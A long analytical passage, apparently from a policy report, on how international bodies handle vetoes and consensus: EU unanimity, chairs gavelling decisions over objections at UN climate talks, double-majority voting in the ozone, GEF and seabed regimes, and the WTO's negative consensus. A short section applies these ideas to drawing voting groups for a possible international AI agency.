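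However, the episode made a more optimistic reading of the December decisions out of date. *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, had treated them as evidence that obstructing a large majority was now too politically damaging.

### Other ways round a veto

The loan instead allowed objectors to opt out. This spared them the cost, but the budget step still required unanimity. Opting out is also harder with sanctions, because targets can evade them through a state that does not apply them.

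"Constructive abstention" is a formal version of the same idea. A government that dislikes a foreign policy decision abstains and promises not to interfere, while the rest go ahead. Euronews (2026) lists it among four tools for getting around a veto, all of which have drawbacks. It depends on the objector's goodwill, so it can help when a government has honest doubts about a measure but does little when the government wants a concession.

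Another tool is the passerelle clause, a treaty provision that lets governments move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting without amending the treaties. Members have not used any of these clauses since they became available in 2009, because activating one requires unanimity and a government that values its veto has reason to block the switch. The foreign policy clause excludes military and defence decisions.

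Members can also make unanimous decisions last longer. In September 2026 the EU renewed its sanctions on individuals and organisations accused of threatening Ukraine's independence. The renewal lasts 36 months, until September 2029 (Council of the EU, *Ukraine's territorial integrity*, 2026). Six-monthly renewals would have given every government six chances to use its veto over that period. The longer term needs unanimity only once, but it also makes the sanctions harder to reconsider if circumstances change.

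### Why small states want to keep the veto

Malta has 0.13% of the EU's population and Germany has 18.5%, but either can block a decision that requires unanimity. Under the double majority, Malta counts as one of the 13 states needed to block by number but adds almost nothing to the population test. *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (Liboreiro, 2026) reports that small members regard the veto as a last resort against the weight of larger ones. Opponents of reform also argue that outvoting a government on foreign policy would weaken democratic legitimacy, because its voters would be bound by a policy their elected government had rejected.

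Ministers rarely outvote large groups, but this does not fully answer the concern, because a small state with an unusual interest may have no group to join. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania together have 1.4% of the EU's population, and a decision about Russia could matter far more to them than to most of the governments that would outvote them. They are among the strongest supporters of sanctions, so Hungary's vetoes have often worked against them. Yet none of the three signed a September 2026 letter asking the EU to limit vetoes. Governments can decline to sign for many reasons, but this suggests that they do not see losing the veto as an easy trade-off.

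Member states enforce EU sanctions themselves, so a government that lost the vote might enforce them half-heartedly, as Maggi and Morelli's model would predict. Unanimity does not solve this problem. In September 2026, after every member had approved 21 packages of sanctions, High Representative Kaja Kallas said that Ukraine had identified more than 5,500 Western and Asian components in Russian weapons (EEAS, *Informal meeting of Foreign Affairs Ministers (GYMNICH)*, 2026).

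Von Ondarza and Stürzer suggest combining more majority voting with a "sovereignty safety net" for vital national interests. This risks a second Luxembourg Compromise, in which each government decides for itself what is vital and the exception becomes the norm. Requiring a government to explain its objection would help somewhat, as would the 1982 principle that the interest must concern the subject under discussion. Neither settles who decides whether an explanation is good enough when governments disagree.

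### Where reform stands in late 2026

The campaign for more majority voting predates Orbán's defeat. Member states had already turned down two Commission initiatives to extend it, as SWP recounts. In May 2023 several governments formed a Group of Friends to look for ways to use the options already in the treaties. Seven of them were still arguing for more majority voting in July 2025, in the Council of the EU's *QMV in CFSP* (2025).

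Orbán's departure strengthened the campaign against unanimity. In May 2026 Germany's foreign minister called for replacing unanimity with a qualified majority, and twelve countries backed the initiative (Fleischmann, 2026, *Germany calls for end to EU unanimity rule to stop decision-making 'standstill'*). Human Rights Watch supported the change in *Hungary's Orban is gone, now the EU unanimity rule should go too* (2026), but noted that several governments might see the veto as vital to their interests.

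Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden signed the September letter. They asked governments to abstain constructively instead of vetoing, and to stop linking foreign policy to "substantially unrelated" matters. They also proposed exploring a move to qualified majority voting, which a government should block only for "substantiated vital reasons". The signatories included Luxembourg, Denmark and Finland, so small states are divided.

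Some of the signatories have used the veto themselves, including Austria, which had obtained its promise about the blacklisted company only weeks earlier. Germany might also lose from the reform it is leading. Verfassungsblog (2026) argued in August that a qualified majority at EU level may be the only realistic way to change Germany's policy towards Israel. The same article called a treaty amendment introducing majority voting in foreign policy "politically unthinkable" for now.

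When foreign ministers met on 2 September, Kallas recommended constructive abstention and other tools already in the treaties. She said members wanted to keep control of foreign policy, and small states in particular feared losing it if the Commission took on more. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* judged any change to the voting rule unlikely in the short term. Supporters also worry about timing, because a Eurosceptic could win the French presidency in 2027.

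Admitting new members may be an easier place to start. Governments currently require unanimity at many intermediate stages of accession talks, although the treaties do not. The requirement comes from each candidate's negotiating framework, as BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* pointed out in October 2026.

The need for unanimity is only part of the obstacle to changing the foreign policy rule. The eleven governments that signed the letter represent 62.5% of the EU's population, so even if a qualified majority could change the rule, they would still be four states and about 11 million people short.

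## Who decides that there is consensus when a state objects?

An EU government with a veto can block a decision by voting no, but a government that relies on consensus depends on the chair of the meeting. The chair asks for objections and brings down the gavel to adopt a text. At UN climate and biodiversity conferences, objections have failed because the chair did not notice a raised sign, treated a speech as mere comment, or heard the objection and adopted the text anyway.

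### A voting rule that members never adopted

The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) has almost 200 members, which meet each year in a Conference of the Parties (COP). At the first COP, in 1995, they could not agree on rules of procedure. According to a note by the UNFCCC secretariat, they decided to follow the draft rules anyway, except for rule 42, on voting.

*Dealing with “Consensus” at the UN Climate Talks* sets out the two options in draft rule 42, which members have never chosen between. Option A would let two-thirds of those present and voting decide once members had exhausted every effort at consensus. Option B would require consensus for everything except financial matters.

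Consensus therefore applies "by default, rather than by design", in the words of Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations*. Most other environmental treaties allow a vote as a last resort, though the biodiversity convention also lacks an agreed rule for voting on matters of substance. Since the climate convention requires consensus to adopt its rules, any state that prefers to have no voting rule can block one. In *A climate of consensus*, Vihma (2011) called the result a "legal vacuum".

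At the first COP, chairs began to decide for themselves whether there was consensus. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, presided and declared the adoption of a plan for the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on developed countries' emissions. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia challenges consensus rule at heart of UN climate talks*, she used a practice in which chairs declare consensus when they judge that support is overwhelming.

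### Copenhagen and Cancún

In Copenhagen in 2009, a group of leaders negotiated an accord in private and brought it to the full conference. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela objected. The conference only "took note" of the accord, so it never became a COP decision.

A year later, in Cancún, Bolivia objected alone. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said the proposed agreements would allow 4°C of warming. He made his position clear by objecting at an informal session, in two working groups and again at the final meetings, according to Third World Resurgence. Notes of the exchange published by the Green Party of Canada show that he also offered to let the conference merely take note of the text, as it had in Copenhagen.

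Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who presided, adopted both texts. She told Solón that consensus "does not mean unanimity" and did not give one delegation a veto (Climate Action's *Cancun agreement is ecocide says UN ambassador*). The decisions, including one that created the Green Climate Fund, took effect. Bolivia threatened to go to court but never brought a case.

### Quicker gavels

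Espinosa let Bolivia speak and then overruled it. Several later presidents brought down the gavel before an objector could get that far.

In Doha in 2012, Russia opposed an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol that limited its use of emission permits left over from the treaty's first period. Its negotiator raised this with the conference's Qatari president before the session. Bose, who took live notes for an Indian environmental centre, wrote at 5:45 p.m. that Russia was blocking the amendment. At 6:46 p.m. he noted that the president had adopted the whole package "all in a flash", and 12 minutes later that Russia was objecting to the adoption. Russia also spoke for Ukraine and Belarus, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group often critical of rich countries. The president replied that the decision reflected the will of the parties as a whole. The following June, the three countries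 retaliated by blocking one strand of the next round of talks.

In Montreal in December 2022, members of the biodiversity convention were about to adopt a plan to protect 30% of the world's land and sea. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) wanted more money from developed countries and said it could not support the text. Within minutes, the chair, China's environment minister Huang Runqiu, acknowledged a supportive remark from Mexico and declared the deal adopted (CNBC Africa's *African objections mar passage of U.N. global nature deal*). Uganda's delegate called it a "coup d'état". A legal adviser said the DRC had made comments but no formal objection, and the DRC's delegate replied that his statement "was formal opposition", the Third World Network reported. At the closing session, however, the DRC's environment minister congratulated the meeting and only asked it to record her country's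 reservations about finance, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2022).

At COP29 in Baku in 2024, the draft text set a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries. Udayavani's *Unpacking India’s fuming response at COP29* reports that an Indian negotiator hurried to tell the hosts that India wanted to speak before the decision. At about 2:30 a.m. the COP29 president, Mukhtar Babayev, adopted the goal without pausing. Observers told the Third World Network that he had paused before other decisions to see whether anyone wished to speak.

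India called the COP29 finance deal an "optical illusion" and opposed its adoption, but only after the gavel had fallen (Arab News, *India opposes COP29 finance deal after it is adopted*, 2024). Azerbaijan's lead negotiator later maintained that no one had formally objected (Nandi, *No objection to decision on NCQG at COP29 in Baku*, 2025). If so, that was largely because India did not get the floor in time.

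### A second hearing after Belém

At the COP30 climate talks in Belém in 2025, Brazil's André Corrêa do Lago adopted several decisions in quick succession. Panama, Uruguay and Colombia protested that they had raised their signs before he adopted them, and then used the word "objection" (InfoAmazonia's *COP30 ends with minimal commitments, Latin American objections* (2025)). Colombia wanted a programme on cutting emissions to cover the move away from fossil fuels. It also objected, on behalf of a group of Latin American states, to a decision on adapting to climate change. Argentina, Paraguay and Sierra Leone also objected to that decision, and the EU, Switzerland and Canada raised concerns, according to the Third World Network.

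Corrêa do Lago suspended the meeting for over an hour. When it resumed, he said he regretted not having known about the points of order, but that the secretariat had confirmed that the decisions were adopted. He suggested that members keep working on both subjects in June 2026 and asked the secretariat to prepare best practices for adopting decisions (IISD's *Challenging COP 30 talks elude consensus on fossil fuels, deforestation*).

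The June talks on adaptation failed, and the subject moved automatically to the next COP, in the Turkish city of Antalya (Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?*). Members there adopted a new decision on adaptation but could not agree on the emissions programme, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The objectors had won a second hearing, but the decisions gavelled in Belém stood unless everyone agreed to change them, even though the objectors said they had never accepted them.

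### Antalya, where the chair gave way

In November 2026, Türkiye and Australia, which shared the presidency of the Antalya conference, proposed an overall political decision called the Antalya Pact. The final draft did not name fossil fuels. *The COP We Need #6*, a campaigner's blog (Goodfellow, 2026), reported that the EU, the UK, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize objected. Counting the EU's 27 members individually, 33 states objected, about a sixth of the membership.

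Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister, told delegates at COP31 that some parties objected and that "these decisions have not been adopted" (Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026)). He ruled out another draft. Members agreed on 36 other agenda items, but COP31 was the first climate summit in 17 years to end without an overall agreement (The Brussels Times' *Marathon climate summit officially ends in stalemate* (2026)).

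Delegations had expected Kurum's announcement. Jen Iris Allan, a scholar who attended, writes in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that they entered the hall knowing the Pact would fail and spent the session arguing about whose fault it was. The EU and its allies pointed to the lack of text on fossil fuels, while the African Group blamed rich countries for not paying what they had promised.

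### What consensus means in law

Neither the climate convention nor its draft rules define consensus, and lawyers and diplomats disagree about what it requires. In Cancún, Solón argued that consensus means no state has explicitly rejected the text. This definition matches the one in the Law of the Sea Convention. It also keeps consensus from becoming a majority vote, as it would if the chair could ignore outnumbered states.

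The opposing argument is that almost 200 states will rarely all agree, and that a consensus rule that gives each of them a veto is a requirement of unanimity. *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) contrasts that reading of consensus with one in which a state that disagrees can stand aside and let the others proceed. Under the second reading, an objection should stop a decision only if the state maintains it after the others have heard it and tried to meet it. Todd Stern, the American envoy in Cancún, went further and said that the body's practice had been "general agreement rather than consensus" (Third World Network).

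The table applies these readings to the disputed decisions. Its judgements about support are rough, since nobody voted.

| Decision | No formal objection before the gavel? | No sustained objection? | Overwhelming support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancún 2010 | No | No | Yes |
| Doha 2012 | Technically yes | No | Probably |
| Montreal 2022 | Disputed | Yes, once the DRC relented | Probably |
| Baku 2024 | Technically yes | No | Unclear |
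| Belém 2025, on adaptation | Disputed | Unclear | Doubtful |

Only the loosest reading of consensus can justify the claim of consensus at Cancún, because Bolivia objected early, formally and to the end. The hosts in Montreal and Baku defended themselves with the strict reading. They accepted that a formal objection would have mattered but denied that anyone had made one. A strict definition therefore protects a state only if the state also has a right to speak before the chair declares the decision adopted.

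The UNFCCC secretariat's guide for presidents and chairs relies partly on "established practices and precedents". Each disputed declaration of consensus that stands may therefore make the next one easier to defend.

### What an overruled state can do

An objecting state's simplest remedy is to have its objection recorded, as Bolivia and the DRC did, but this leaves the decision in force. Under the draft rules a state can also appeal against a president's ruling on a point of order. The ruling stands unless a majority of those voting overturns it, so a state with few allies would probably lose.

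An objecting state has little recourse in court either. The climate convention lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted this in advance, and hardly any have. In any case, Bolivia's complaint was about the actions of a conference president, not those of another state.

An overruled state can retaliate by withholding consensus at a later meeting, as Russia did in 2013. It can also ignore many of these decisions, which often bind only the states that accept them. For example, an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol binds only the states that ratify it. This limits the harm and may be one reason chairs have dared to overrule objectors. If an agency imposed a penalty by declaring consensus over an objection, the target would have much more to lose, and the agency would have no vote count to show that the decision was valid.

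### Does consensus protect large states better?

The cases only partly support the idea that consensus protects large states better than small ones, which we might expect because a chair has more to fear from offending a powerful state. Russia, which has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and India, the world's most populous country, both lost, while six much weaker states won in Copenhagen.

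Allies seem to matter at least as much as power. Bolivia blocked consensus in 2009, when five other states also objected, but failed to do so in 2010, when it objected alone. But Espinosa may also have been more determined than the Danish hosts because she had seen what happened to them. Timing matters too. The objectors in Belém outnumbered the six in Copenhagen, but they had not got the floor before the gavel fell.

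Presidents did overrule powerful objectors differently from weak ones. Espinosa told Bolivia openly that its objection did not count. In Doha and Baku, the presidents acted before Russia and India, respectively, had formally objected from the floor. No president in these cases declared consensus after hearing a formal objection from a major power. The Moscow Times noted in 2013 that earlier decisions had ignored Bolivia or the oil exporters in OPEC, but never a country as powerful as Russia. Russia could also retaliate by holding up later talks, whereas Bolivia got little beyond a record of its protest.

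Some objections also succeed before the final session and so do not appear in its disputes. Russia and the Arab Group rejected the first draft of the Antalya decision, which mentioned a Brazilian plan for moving away from fossil fuels (Goodfellow 2026, in *The COP we need*). Chatterjee and Kung report that several developing countries privately told the presidency they could not join a consensus that included voluntary plans of this kind. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, so these states did not need to object in public.

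The small island states could block the Pact but could not add the wording they wanted. Neither could the EU, despite having far more money and influence. Consensus favoured those who wanted less in the text, including several large oil producers.

### Would a vote have saved the Antalya Pact?

Panama had warned before the final session that it would use its veto to object to any outcome that did not open the way to majority voting. Vanuatu helped to block the Pact days after its climate minister had complained about a "small group of states" blocking progress.

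A vote might not have given either country what it wanted. Under option A of draft rule 42, 66 yes votes would have defeated the 33 objectors. Many developing countries said they were willing to adopt the Pact despite its faults, so it might well have passed without naming fossil fuels.

A stronger text might also have had a chance in a vote. According to Chatterjee and Kung, the EU claimed that 130 countries, almost exactly two-thirds of the membership, wanted the decision to include the plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung counter that more than 100 developing countries did not support it. The convention has fewer than 200 members, so the two counts cannot both be right, but without a vote neither side had to prove its figure.

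In Antalya, Tuvalu asked for a working group to examine voting options, but the Arab Group insisted that consensus was the only way forward (Goodfellow). A separate proposal by Papua New Guinea and Mexico to amend the convention stayed on hold. The convention allows three-quarters of those voting to adopt an amendment as a last resort, but members settle their agenda by consensus, so opponents can keep the proposal from reaching a vote. The talks on decision-making ended without agreement and moved to the next COP.

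Oil exporters are one reason the rule has remained a draft, and a dispute between developed and developing countries is another. Ronneberg, a Pacific climate adviser, recalled in Scoop's *Mixed responses to PNG's call for voting at Cancun* that developed countries were originally willing to let a majority decide simple questions. For questions such as finance, they wanted a double majority that took account of how much each country paid, which developing countries refused.

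## What happens when rich and poor countries must each agree?

A double majority across groups divides members by their interests, such as into donors and recipients, and requires a majority in each group. Neither group can impose a decision on the other, and no single state has the veto it would have under consensus. Developing countries accepted this kind of double majority for protecting the ozone layer in 1990, but turned one down for climate finance. The EU's double majority instead counts the same states twice, by number and by population.

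Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, recounts that developing countries first objected to special voting rights for interest groups, which they saw as privileges for a few states. They later accepted groups of equal weight. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, for example, industrialised countries, oil exporters and other developing countries originally had 600 votes per group.

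### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members can tighten the limits through an "adjustment", which at first needed the support of two-thirds of those voting. The states in favour also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. Rich countries used most of them, so no adjustment could pass without the support of some of the largest users.

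Under the original text, in EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, the cut to half of 1986 levels applied unless two-thirds of those voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with slightly more than a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place.

In London in 1990, members replaced the consumption test for adjustments. Under UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting.

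The new voting rule was part of a larger bargain. Developed countries agreed to pay the extra costs that developing countries would face in giving up the chemicals, through a new Multilateral Fund. Developing countries accepted the limits but got ten more years to meet them. If the promised help fell short, a developing country could report that it was unable to comply. The others then could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting had considered the case. Decisions on such cases and on the Fund also need both majorities.

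Each group had good reason to want its own majority, because members could be bound by adjustments they had voted against. According to the clause in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment binds every member, normally six months after official notice. In the version of the procedure published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, proposals must reach governments six months before the meeting, and members vote only "as a last resort".

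The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee approves its spending. UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee* gives seven seats to developing countries and seven to the others, and the chair alternates between the groups each year. If consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting and a majority in each group. When all 14 members vote, it needs at least ten votes, including four from each group. A project backed by all seven recipients and three donors would get ten votes but fail because it lacked a majority of donors. UNEP's *Executive Committee* gives the purpose as "ensuring that neither donors nor recipients dominate" the Fund.

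The treaty has worked well. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others, and the United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and should recover by around mid-century. But members seem to have made every adjustment by consensus, so the double majority probably mattered mainly as the known alternative if talks failed. The money, the ban on trading the chemicals with non-members, and the arrival of substitutes may all have mattered more than the voting rule. Still, members tightened the rules repeatedly even though each group had a veto.

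### Counting money as well as countries

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries. It began as a pilot programme at the World Bank. In 1992 the participants agreed to restructure it, and the new climate and biodiversity conventions also called for restructuring. In Geneva in March 1994, governments accepted a founding document that promised democratic governance but also "due weight to the funding efforts of all donors".

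The Global Environment Facility's (GEF) voting rule combines the UN's principle of one state, one vote with the World Bank's practice of weighting votes by financial contribution. The GEF Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. If consensus on a matter of substance seems unattainable, any member can demand a vote. The proposal then passes only if the countries supporting it make up at least 60% of all participating countries and have provided at least 60% of all contributions. Most council members represent several countries and can cast each one's vote separately.

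Both percentages apply to the total, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. A single country can block a proposal only if it has provided more than 40% of the money. The GEF Council has rarely, if ever, held a formal vote.

An advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide which countries are rich. The weights also adjust automatically, though slowly, because the GEF counts each country's total contributions to date. If a country provides 20% of the first $10 billion and then stops contributing, it still has 10% of the weight after others have added another $10 billion. A new donor that provided 20% of the second $10 billion would have the same weight.

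### Buyers and sellers

Commodity agreements divide members by whether they sell or buy a product, instead of by wealth. The Common Fund for Commodities (2026) defines them as agreements whose members include producers and consumers "covering the bulk of world trade" in a product. Sellers usually want higher prices than buyers do, so neither side would want to join an organisation that the other controlled. Forethought adds that these bodies can weight votes fairly easily, because their work is narrow and governments can measure exports and imports.

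Weighting votes within each group can restore the individual veto that a double majority is supposed to avoid. The International Coffee Agreement of 2007, for example, gives exporting and importing countries 1,000 votes each. Each member has five basic votes and gets the rest according to its average trade over the previous four years. If consensus fails, a decision needs 70% of the votes cast on each side, so any member with more than 30% of its side's votes can block it alone. The EU, which counts as a single importer, is probably large enough to do so.

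### The seabed chambers

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. In 1982, according to Wolfrum, American negotiators complained that it did not give a proportionate voice to the countries its decisions would affect most. In 1994, governments tried to win over such critics by dropping a three-quarters voting requirement for some decisions and giving vetoes to groups of states, called chambers, in the authority's 36-member council.

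The rule appears in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). If efforts to reach consensus fail, most substantive decisions need the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and they pass only if no chamber has a majority against them. Three chambers have four members each, and the fourth consists of the developing states elected to represent special interests or their regions. In the following example, 20 states belong to the developing chamber and four belong to none.

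| Chamber | Members | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major consumers and importers of the metals | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the metals | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Developing states | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| States in no chamber | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 33 | 3 |

The proposal has 92% support, but it fails because three of the four investors oppose it. The developing states would need 11 votes to block it as a chamber, and states that belong to no chamber could help block it only if 13 states in total voted against it.

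If one investor changed its vote to yes, the chamber would split 2–2 and the proposal would pass, since no chamber would have a majority against it. The ozone treaty is stricter because each group must have a majority in favour, so a tie blocks the proposal.

The default is reversed for mining plans that the authority's technical commission recommends. The council can reject such a plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days. Two investors could therefore save a plan that the other 34 members wanted to reject. The commission makes its recommendations by simple majority, so 21 of its current 41 experts could in effect approve a mine that nearly every government on the council opposed.

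### The dispute over mining rules

The chambers have had little to do with the authority's main dispute, which is over regulations for commercial mining, because the council must adopt those by consensus. It has worked on them since 2014 and was still far from finished in July 2026, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Members had not yet settled how to share the profits or even which kinds of mineral deposit the regulations would cover. The talks resume in March 2027.

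IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that 46 countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause on seabed mining, while others complain about the delay. A vote by chambers might not have settled the matter either. Three exporters that feared competition from seabed mining could have blocked the regulations, and so could three investors that found them too strict.

The drafters of the 1994 agreement tried to prevent this kind of deadlock. If a state asks for the regulations on behalf of a company that intends to mine, the council must finish them within two years. If it misses the deadline, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application without the regulations. Wolfrum concluded in 1995 that opponents could not ultimately use the consensus rule to block mining. Nauru (now Naoero) made such a request in 2021, and the council missed the 2023 deadline.

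The company behind that request, The Metals Company, did not wait for the authority. In 2025 its American subsidiary asked the US government for permits to explore and mine many of the same areas. The United States was a provisional member of the authority until 1998 but never became a full one, although the 1994 agreement was written to guarantee it a seat on the council. In July 2026 members elected Italy to one of the consumer seats on the understanding that Italy would give it up if the United States joined.

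That same month the council extended another subsidiary's exploration contract by five years. Greenpeace called this a "dangerous precedent", but the 1994 agreement requires the council to grant an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to follow its plan and could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if market conditions do not yet justify mining. France, Germany and others stressed that the extension did not prejudge a separate inquiry into the company's compliance.

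Members could not agree on whether to ask an international tribunal about the legality of mining outside the authority. The full assembly could have voted on the question once efforts to reach consensus had failed, but members chose to keep talking. They also filled 18 council seats by acclamation. Governments at the IAEA and in the EU also avoid votes, even when the rules allow them.

By late September 2026 the American ocean agency had certified the company's exploration application, a step towards a licence, and conservation groups had sued (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company expects a permit decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). The areas claimed under the American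 process now rival the authority's licences in size (The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026)). The deadlock has so far kept commercial mining from starting under the authority, but it has also given companies a reason to seek permits elsewhere.

### Drawing the groups for an AI agency

An AI agency could put countries with major chip makers or frontier developers (the companies that build the most advanced models) in one group and all other countries in another. If both groups had to agree, countries without an AI industry could not impose limits on those that have one, and the countries with the industry could not write the rules alone.

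The first group might be too small for this to work. If it contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Adding chip-industry states such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would remove those vetoes, but the three could then outvote the two states the rules would affect most. Both might refuse to join on those terms. Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips, but China would almost certainly oppose giving it a seat.

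Donors to the ozone fund broadly share an interest in spending their money well, so a majority of them can represent the interests of most donors. The two leading AI states, however, are rivals, and a majority of AI powers might consist only of one of them and its allies.

The membership of such groups would also change quickly. The Montreal Protocol's developing group consists of developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person when they joined, or at some point before 1999. Kuwait still sits with the developing countries on the Fund's committee, while Kazakhstan sits with the developed ones. A fund can work despite a few such oddities because most countries' relative wealth changes slowly, but a list of leading AI states could be out of date within a year or two.

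The seabed assembly redraws its lists before each council election, but Wolfrum found the categories hard to apply. For instance, the text was unclear on whether a country had to consume 2% of the world's supply of one metal or an average of 2% across all of them. Sorting countries into categories would be harder for an AI agency, because a company may have its headquarters in one country and train its models in another, on chips from a third.

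Formulas like those for coffee and the GEF would avoid arguments over each list, but they could create a bad incentive. The GEF gives a country more votes for contributing more money, which is what a fund needs. An AI agency that assigned votes by computing power would reward countries for building more of it, even if the agency's purpose was to limit it. It would be simpler to review the groups every year against published criteria and keep them fixed for any decision already under way, so that no state could change the result by switching groups.

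## How did the WTO make rulings almost impossible to block, and why did that fail?

In 1995 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers most of the world's trade rules, adopted negative consensus for trade disputes, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member present agrees to reject it. The system produced binding rulings for more than twenty years, until the United States stopped the WTO's appeals court from hearing cases by blocking appointments to its vacant seats.

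### When the loser had a veto

The WTO grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that governed trade from 1948. When one member accused another of breaking the rules, a panel of three or five experts usually heard the case and wrote a report. The report became binding only if the members adopted it by consensus, so any government, including the loser, could block it.

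One such case concerned Section 337 of the US Tariff Act, which set a separate procedure for imports accused of infringing patents. The European Economic Community (EEC) complained, and a panel found that the procedure discriminated against foreign goods. The United States blocked the panel's report all five times it came before the GATT Council, the fifth time on 22 June 1989 (Raghavan 1989, *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law*). It must have relented later, because the WTO's *Reports* database lists the ruling as adopted. Canada's veto lasted, since members never adopted a ruling against its duties on European beef.

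Blocking was common but not the norm. According to the WTO's *GATT disputes*, a history by the organisation's secretariat, GATT disputes produced 136 reports between 1948 and 1995, and members adopted 96 of them. The accused state blocked 28, or about one in five. The other 12 failed for different reasons, mostly because members never considered them for adoption. The results depended a good deal on who had lost:

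| Accused member | Reports | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| EEC | 35 | 19 (54%) |
| United States | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| All others | 61 | 8 (13%) |

The two biggest traders may have had less to fear from defying a ruling, or the cases against them may have been harder. Either way, the veto mostly benefited the strongest members, even though every member formally had one.

Losing governments still complied more often than you would expect. Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993), in *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, traced all 207 complaints they could find up to the end of 1989. The ruling went against the accused state in 68 cases. They learned the outcome of 67, and in 60 of those (90%) the complainant got at least part of what it wanted. In 37, the loser removed the offending measure entirely in response to the ruling. They suggest that a clear defeat can even help a government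 by letting it blame GATT law for an unpopular change. The United States also had its own reason to keep the system alive, because it brought more of the successful complaints than anyone else.

The 90% figure overstates the system's success because it leaves out governments that gave up before a ruling. Hudec and colleagues identified nine valid complaints that governments had abandoned because they thought the procedure would not help them. The record also got worse after their study ended. Members adopted only 11 of the 27 reports from 1990 to 1995, and in October 1993 the GATT Council heard that disputes were increasing and fewer were being resolved, according to Raghavan (1993).

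### The reversal of 1995

The new rules are in the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*. A Dispute Settlement Body made up of all members still makes the decisions, but the Understanding reverses the default for four of those decisions.

| Decision | Article | What happens unless members agree by consensus to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | 6.1 | The complainant gets its panel by the second meeting at which the request is on the agenda |
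| Adopting a panel's report | 16.4 | Members adopt it within 60 days of circulation, unless a party appeals |
| Adopting a ruling on appeal | 17.14 | Members adopt it within 30 days, and both parties must accept it |
| Authorising retaliation | 22.6 | Members authorise it within 30 days after the loser's time to comply runs out |

Retaliation usually means raising tariffs on the loser's goods, and it may do no more harm than the loser caused. If the loser disputes the amount, an arbitrator sets it, and the retaliation is then authorised in the same way.

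To save a ruling, the winner only has to attend the meeting and object to its rejection. Members appear never to have rejected a ruling by consensus, as you would expect when the winner would have to go along with it.

The two sides sometimes agree to wait. A panel circulated its report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles on 28 July 2026, so the 60 days ran out in late September. At the request of both governments, members have postponed considering it until 17 December. In a similar case in April, the United States noted that the report would later come up under the "negative consensus decision rule" unless a party appealed first (USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026)).

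The reversal still has some effect where members have already adopted a ruling. SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that in late 2025 members authorised the EU to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives. Under the GATT, the United States could have blocked this by objecting.

Since the losing side could no longer block a faulty ruling, the Understanding let it appeal on points of law. A permanent Appellate Body of seven people would hear these appeals, with three members on each case, and finish within 90 days. The Appellate Body was the main protection against a bad panel report, and it turned out to be the weak point of the system.

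### The seats that one member could keep empty

The Dispute Settlement Body decides by ordinary consensus unless the Understanding says otherwise, and there is no fallback vote if consensus fails. This rule applies to appointments to the Appellate Body, so a single government could block the appointment of the people who would make future rulings, even though it could not block a ruling itself.

Members of the Appellate Body serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. A state that blocks every appointment and reappointment will therefore empty the court within four years, without ever winning a vote. The court will become unable to hear appeals even sooner, because each appeal needs three members.

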